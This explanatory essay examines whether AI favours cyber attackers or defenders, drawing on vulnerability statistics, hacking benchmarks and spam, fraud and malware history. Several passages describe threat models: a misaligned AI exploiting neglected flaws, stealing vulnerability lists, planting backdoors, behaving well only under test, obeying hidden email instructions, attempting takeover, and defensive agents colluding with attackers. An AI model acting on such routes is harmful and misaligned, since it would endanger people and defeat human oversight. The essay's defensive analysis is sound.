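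Glasswing has therefore shown that defenders can remove many more flaws without visibly giving attackers the advantage some people had feared, but not yet that AI prevents attacks. Prevention might take longer to appear, since attackers probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch.

Repairing the extra flaws may also matter more against a hostile AI than against today's criminals. Human attackers have limited time, so they exploit only the few most profitable flaws. The other 98% or so are harmless mainly because nobody spends time on them. An AI running thousands of copies could try them all, so repairing a flaw that criminals would have ignored might still block an AI. The published statistics can't include this benefit because no such attacker has appeared.

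However, the attackers in this study didn't have Mythos Preview. Because the defenders had clearly better tools, the study doesn't show how they would do against an equally capable opponent. Mosk says that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the relative capabilities of the two sides.

The firms also know about many flaws they haven't published. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while the estimated rise in disclosures is about 470 a month for all thirteen firms. Some of the rest may have been false alarms or flaws in software that other organisations own. Any real ones form a list of open holes in important software, which an AI could steal by breaking into one of these companies.

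Companies outside the project gained a little. Independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws in other firms' software had no access to the model. Mosk estimates that after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They seem to have moved to software where they weren't competing with the model.

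### Faster attackers and more to attack

While defenders worked through their backlogs, models became much better at attacking. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. AISI also tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, an attack that takes 32 steps. According to R&D World, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a version tested weeks later completed it in six. The later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

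The networks in AISI's 32-step test had no active defenders, so the results show what a model could do to a neglected network, and many real networks are neglected. OpenAI's models made similar progress, going from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking exercises between August and November 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Tuskira thinks a company typically needs at least three months, as long as that improvement took, to install one repair.

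Some people expect a short period in which defenders have the advantage. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* says this "defenders' window" is limited and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, writes that the attack on Hugging Face showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' abilities in real networks. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated in spring 2026 that organisations had three to five months to get ahead before AI-driven attacks became normal. All three sell AI or security products, so they gain when customers hurry. But if their warnings are right, a hospital that delays could suffer serious harm.

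Defenders can also limit what an attacker gains from a flaw they haven't closed. Palo Alto Networks reports that in some cases intruders now start taking data 39 seconds after getting in, which leaves no time for a person to respond. Bourzikas recommends dividing networks into separate parts, so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the others. This is especially useful for old equipment. A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business will never get another security fix, but the hospital can block it from communicating with anything except the computer that stores its images.

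The *attack surface*, meaning all the points an attacker could strike, is also growing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tripled the volume of changes to software. This growth could keep flaws from running low, even if AI also speeds up repair. Suppose programmers add 30 flaws a month and defenders remove a tenth of all existing flaws each month. The total settles at 300, because a tenth of 300 is 30. If AI triples the speed of both programming and repair, programmers add 90 flaws a month, defenders remove three tenths of the total, and the total still settles at 300. Defenders gain only if AI speeds up repair more than it speeds up the writing of flawed code. It might, since an AI can check new code before anyone uses it, when there are no installed copies to update.

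AI agents create another kind of security hole. An assistant that reads a manager's email and can also make payments might obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message, even if the email program has no flaw. Developers can train an assistant to ignore such instructions, but they can't prove that it always will, so it is safer to limit what it may do without asking. Companies have a reason not to set those limits, because an assistant that has to ask for approval saves them less work.

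Aspen Digital, part of an American policy institute, looked across cybersecurity for falling threats, fewer vulnerabilities and smaller losses. It concluded that defenders may finally be gaining momentum, especially in software security. But a hostile AI can choose the weakest field to attack, so it could still have an easier route even if defenders do well in software.

### Staff, diseases and power grids

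Software is unusually easy to repair because a fix, once written, can be copied with almost no effort. Defenders in other fields have to repeat much of the work for each person or machine they protect.

An attacker who can't break into a company's computers may be able to persuade an employee to help. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, until its overworked maintainer trusted them to publish new versions. They then hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in 2024 after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. An AI could befriend hundreds of maintainers at once in this way, and those with a long queue of AI-generated reports might be especially grateful for help.

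Attackers might run out of flaws to find in a program, but they can always make up new lies. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast software with missile defense, where they expect more investment on both sides to keep helping the attacker. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through. Ten missiles would produce about one hit and a hundred would produce about ten, even though the ship fired ten times as many interceptors. They don't analyze deception, but it looks more like missile defense than like software. If filters and alert employees stop 99.9% of fraudulent messages, an attacker who sends 100,000 convincing ones will fool about 100 people.

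Companies can't make their employees impossible to deceive, but they can limit what a deceived employee is able to do. For example, a bank can require two people to approve a large payment and have them phone the customer on a number already in its files. A rule like this costs little and could take effect within days. It may fail if an AI can imitate the customer's voice and has also taken over the phone line, or if busy staff stop following it.

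In biology, testing, making and distributing a remedy takes longer than designing it. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days after the virus's genome was published. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, after large trials. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to inject people one at a time. An AI that cut the design work to an hour would have saved only a few days.

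*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. If so, defenders could have a large lead in AI and still lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

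Attackers in biology have slow steps too. They need materials, equipment and somebody who can do the laboratory work, and an AI that can't do that work itself has to recruit that person. Defenders can make the materials harder to get by checking orders of genetic material for dangerous sequences. They can also prepare defenses that don't depend on knowing the disease in advance, such as stockpiles of good masks and better ventilation in public buildings. These take years to build, but unlike a vaccine for an unknown disease, they can be ready before an attack.

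Power and supply systems change the most slowly. An industrial controller may stay in service for twenty years, so even if an AI designed a perfectly secure one tomorrow, a utility replacing its controllers at a steady rate over that period would need two decades to install it everywhere. Replacing damaged equipment after an attack can also be slow, because manufacturers build large power transformers to order and a utility can wait two years or more for one. If an attacker destroyed many at once, utilities would be competing for orders from the same few factories.

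Older equipment can also protect a system, because people can run it by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the control computers of several electricity companies. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the supply within hours. A fully automatic grid without such crews might have been without power for much longer, so a utility that modernises its equipment for security also has to keep people who can run it without computers.

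## What spam, fraud and malware defense show

Since the 1990s, automated defenses against spam, payment fraud and malicious software have faced opponents who adapt. Neither side has won any of these contests. People who expect defenders to keep up with AI can cite this record as a precedent, so it matters why the defenses held.

### Running to stay in place

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen noted that, in the fossil record, a group of related species seemed about as likely to die out after a long history as when it was new. To explain this, he reasoned that each species' competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving, so the species must keep adapting just to hold its place. He called this the *Red Queen* hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is.

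The hypothesis explains why the two sides stay evenly matched. Six years later, the biologists Dawkins and Krebs asked in *Arms races between and within species* what might let one side pull ahead. Their best-known answer is the *life-dinner principle*. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses dies. Being slow therefore reduces a rabbit's descendants more than a fox's, so rabbits evolve speed faster. In general, the side with more to lose should adapt faster.

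That side isn't always the defender. Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle* says that a parasite which fails against its host usually dies, while the host usually loses only some of its chances to reproduce. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko) contrasts this with the *rare-enemy principle*, under which a species evolves little defense against an enemy it seldom meets, even a deadly one. Dawkins and Krebs thought lopsided arms races could drive a species to extinction, according to the blog Evilutionary Biologist (2008).

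### Spam

Early spam filters blocked messages that contained suspicious words, so spammers misspelled them. Around 2002, *Bayesian* filters became popular. They count how often each word appears in mail that people have already sorted into spam and ordinary messages. Suppose a message starts out equally likely to be either. If it contains "free", which is eight times as common in spam, the odds become 8 to 1 that it is spam. If it also contains "linguistics", which is fifty times as common in ordinary mail, the odds become 8 to 50, or about a 14% chance of spam. Spammers soon learned to pad their messages with innocent words.

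Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. They used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481, while a filter adjusted for these additions missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

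The prepared filter had an unrealistic advantage, because it knew exactly what the spammer could change and the penalty for each change. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other, and the game never settled. Spammers overused certain innocent words until the filter learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammers then switched to other words, the old ones looked innocent again, and the cycle repeated. The researchers expected that such filters would always need regular human help.

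Spam filters have done well. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox. But a successful defense can still be expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue. Rao and Reiley thought the harm would have been much greater if firms had not already spent money on filtering.

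### Payment fraud

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied code is useless. But typing a card number into a website doesn't use the chip, so online fraud was an obvious alternative for thieves.

The table shows fraud in 2023 for every 10,000 spent, in the local currency. The figures come from *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026) by Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The American figures cover only debit cards, while the others also cover credit cards.

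| Cards | In person | Remote, mostly online |
|---|---|---|
| European Economic Area | 0.70 | 10.30 |
| Australia | 1.00 | 19.20 |
| US, smaller debit networks such as Star and Pulse | 5.10 | more than 19.20 |
| US, networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 14.20 | more than 19.20 |

In Australia, remote payments had 19 times the fraud rate of in-person payments. Hayashi (2025) found in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that online fraud surged in many countries soon after they adopted chip cards, but rose gradually in the United States.

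The United States, which didn't begin moving to chips in earnest until 2015, also shows the harm of a slow rollout. The Atlanta Fed (2020), summarising Hayashi's earlier research, reports that in 2012, 2015 and 2016 the American rate of in-person fraud was more than three times that of Australia, France or the United Kingdom, partly because a smaller share of American payments used chips. Counterfeit fraud on debit networks of the Visa and Mastercard type still did not fall between 2015 and 2021, probably in part because American cards kept their magnetic stripes, so thieves could use a copied stripe at any terminal that accepted one.

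Chips also changed who bore the losses from in-person fraud. On those networks, the banks that issue cards lost less, while merchants and cardholders lost more, according to Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*. Online fraud later hit merchants on the smaller networks especially hard, with their losses rising from $5.40 to $12.80 per $10,000 spent between 2021 and 2023.

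Since 2020, European law has required a second proof of identity for many payments, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. In 2024, card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't apply, according to the European Banking Authority (2025). Criminals responded by persuading customers to approve the payments themselves. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers that year, mostly because of such scams. The Authority describes the overall fraud rate as stable at about 0.002% of the value of all payments, but the amount stolen rose by a fifth in a year, from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, and a rate rounded to one digit could hide such a rise.

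### Britain in 2025

Losses to fraud equal the value of attempts multiplied by the share that gets through. If the value of attempts doubles, defenders have to halve that share to keep losses the same.

In Britain, losses to *unauthorised* fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment, fell by 5% to £703 million in 2025, although the published figures imply that the value of attempted fraud rose by about 6%. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says banks stopped £1.68 billion of it, or 70p of every pound attempted. TechRound reports that they had stopped 67p the year before, so the share that got through fell by about a tenth. The number of successful cases rose by 11%, and the average theft fell from about £216 to £185. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that criminals may be choosing smaller amounts to avoid setting off the banks' alarms.

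Banks did worse against scams in which customers approve the payment. Losses to these scams were about £580 million (the £1.28 billion total minus unauthorised fraud), roughly a sixth more than the year before. Investment, purchase and romance scams reached record highs, while losses to people impersonating chief executives or sending false invoices fell to record lows.

In *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, Tennant attributes much of the growth in fraud to criminals' use of AI. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write in a foreword to UK Finance's report that criminals use AI to write convincing messages and to fake a customer's face when opening an account. Banks, they say, use it to notice when someone with the right password isn't behaving like the account's owner. Across more than 100 million accounts at nine British institutions, BioCatch counted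 62% more scam attempts in 2025 and 140% more phishing attempts (tricking people into revealing passwords or card details).

If scam attempts rose by 62% everywhere and losses rose by only a sixth, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by more than a quarter. That would be a good result for the defenders, even though they lost more money. The comparison is loose, because nine institutions aren't the whole industry and BioCatch benefits when banks worry about scams. None of these figures separates scams that used AI from those that didn't.

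### Malware

Early antivirus programs recognised a virus by its *signature*, a piece of code that appeared in every copy. Antivirus companies collected new viruses and sent the signatures to their customers, which protected those the virus had not yet reached. By the early 1990s, some virus writers were producing viruses that rewrote their own code as they spread, so no single signature matched every copy.

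Defenders then began judging programs by their behavior. They ran a suspicious program in a *sandbox*, an isolated imitation of a computer, and watched what it did. A program that encrypts thousands of documents within minutes is probably there to demand a ransom, whatever its code looks like. Malware writers responded with programs that did nothing harmful when they detected a sandbox, which is a close precedent for an AI that behaves well only during tests. Defenders then had to monitor programs continuously on the machines where people used them. Many attackers now log in with stolen passwords and use the administrators' own tools instead of installing anything.

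Malware defense has no failure rate as reliable as those for card fraud. Banks know the value of every payment and soon hear from customers who have lost money, but nobody can count unnoticed infections. BioCatch reports that fraud using malware declined at British banks in 2025, apparently because manipulating customers worked better. Victims usually bear the cost of an infection, since most software licences limit what the maker owes them.

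Some single incidents have caused huge losses. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, wiped computers around the world, including most of those at the shipping company Maersk. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, partly because one copy of some essential records had survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline. Defenders can also cause the damage themselves, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

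### Whether the record applies to a misaligned AI

Automated defenses against spam, fraud and malware have kept up with attackers for three decades without ever winning outright. That was enough because no single loss was fatal and the attackers were human. Optimists and pessimists can agree on this record and still disagree about which of the conditions behind it would hold against a misaligned AI.

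Defenders had plenty of practice. UK Finance (2026) counted 3.81 million successful frauds in Britain in 2025 that customers had not authorised, and a bank can learn from each case it identifies. Sharing examples helps too. When UK Finance passed its intelligence to a major online platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements. AI developers can get similar practice from everyday misbehavior, such as agents that cheat on tests or exceed their permissions, and will also get it from criminals who use AI. But an AI seriously trying to take over would be rare, and its methods might only partly resemble the everyday cases.

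Each loss was also small enough to absorb. Dalvi and colleagues called one missed spam message "relatively insignificant", and in their tests they penalised blocking a real message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as letting spam through. At the highest penalty, the ordinary filter missed 165 spam messages instead of 94, even before the spammer changed anything. That choice is sensible for spam. Against an AI above the danger threshold, missing an attack is the worse error, because it could be final, while a false alarm only wastes time and money. Defenders could make their detectors far stricter, but people would then have to deal with many more false alarms.

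The biological principles also depend on survivable losses. Rabbits get faster because foxes kill the slow ones and the others breed. The life-dinner principle therefore only works in a population, and humanity facing a takeover is more like a single rabbit. Having everything to lose gives it a strong motive to prepare, but it couldn't learn from a successful takeover.

Van Valen's pattern is also less comforting than optimists suggest. A species that keeps pace with its enemies still has a steady chance of extinction, which adds up over time. At 1% a year, the chance of disaster within fifty years is about 39%. A constant rate is therefore good enough for card fraud but not for a catastrophe.

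Defenders also made attacks unprofitable without making them impossible. Suppose a spammer pays $10 to send a million messages, and one in every 100,000 that arrive leads to a $30 sale. With no filter, the spammer makes ten sales and takes in $300. A filter that stops 90% of messages cuts this to $30 on average, and one that stops 99% cuts it to $3, so the spammer loses money even though 10,000 messages still arrive. But if each sale were worth $30 million, the spammer would still profit on average with a filter that stopped 99.99%.

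The simulated spammer in Dalvi's experiment would also add at most 20 words, because further changes would have cost more than a delivered message was worth. An AI that expected to gain control of the world would not have this limit.

AI also makes each attempt cheaper. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin say that criminal networks run scam compounds staffed by trafficking victims, which shows how much human labour these scams have needed. An AI that can hold thousands of conversations at once removes most of that labour cost for criminals, and a misaligned AI would avoid the same cost.

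Deterrence can still work against an AI with something to lose. If its developers will shut it down or retrain it when they detect an attempt, a single failure ends its plans, as it does for the parasite. But if the AI waits for better odds, people have fewer small attempts to learn from.

Courts and banks also helped. A British police unit funded by the financial industry has made 2,445 arrests and secured 1,110 convictions since 2004. In 2025, members of UK Finance disrupted 12,438 *money mules*, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. Courts can't imprison an escaped AI, but people can freeze the accounts, disconnect the servers and arrest the human helpers it might depend on. These methods should work best before the AI has its own infrastructure. They are much weaker if a government protects the attacker, as happened with NotPetya.

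The people who lose money to fraud often can't prevent the loss, and this may be the most useful warning for AI. The life-dinner principle works in nature because the rabbit risks its own life if it doesn't run fast enough. American merchants bear much of the cost of online fraud, but they don't design the cards. Britain changed the incentives in October 2024, when its payments regulator required banks and payment firms to refund customers tricked into paying scammers, up to £85,000 a case, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. In the first year, firms refunded 88% of the losses that the rule covered.

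UK Finance says these refunds help victims without stopping the fraud. It wants technology companies to pay too, since 66% of the scams in which customers approve the payment begin online. It represents the banks, so it has an interest in this, but its argument about incentives is sound. A developer that tests a dangerous AI carelessly would likewise bear only a small part of the harm if the AI escaped. Governments could change that with liability rules, as Britain did for banks. But a rule that makes the developer pay afterwards can do little to prevent a loss that nobody survives, so it would have to apply to smaller failures or to the precautions themselves.

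Finally, the defensive tools in these contests could not collude with attackers. Spammers could fool a Bayesian filter, but they couldn't bargain with it, because it only counted words. The same is true of many of the AI systems that banks use to flag unusual payments, but it may not be true of capable agents that might replace them.
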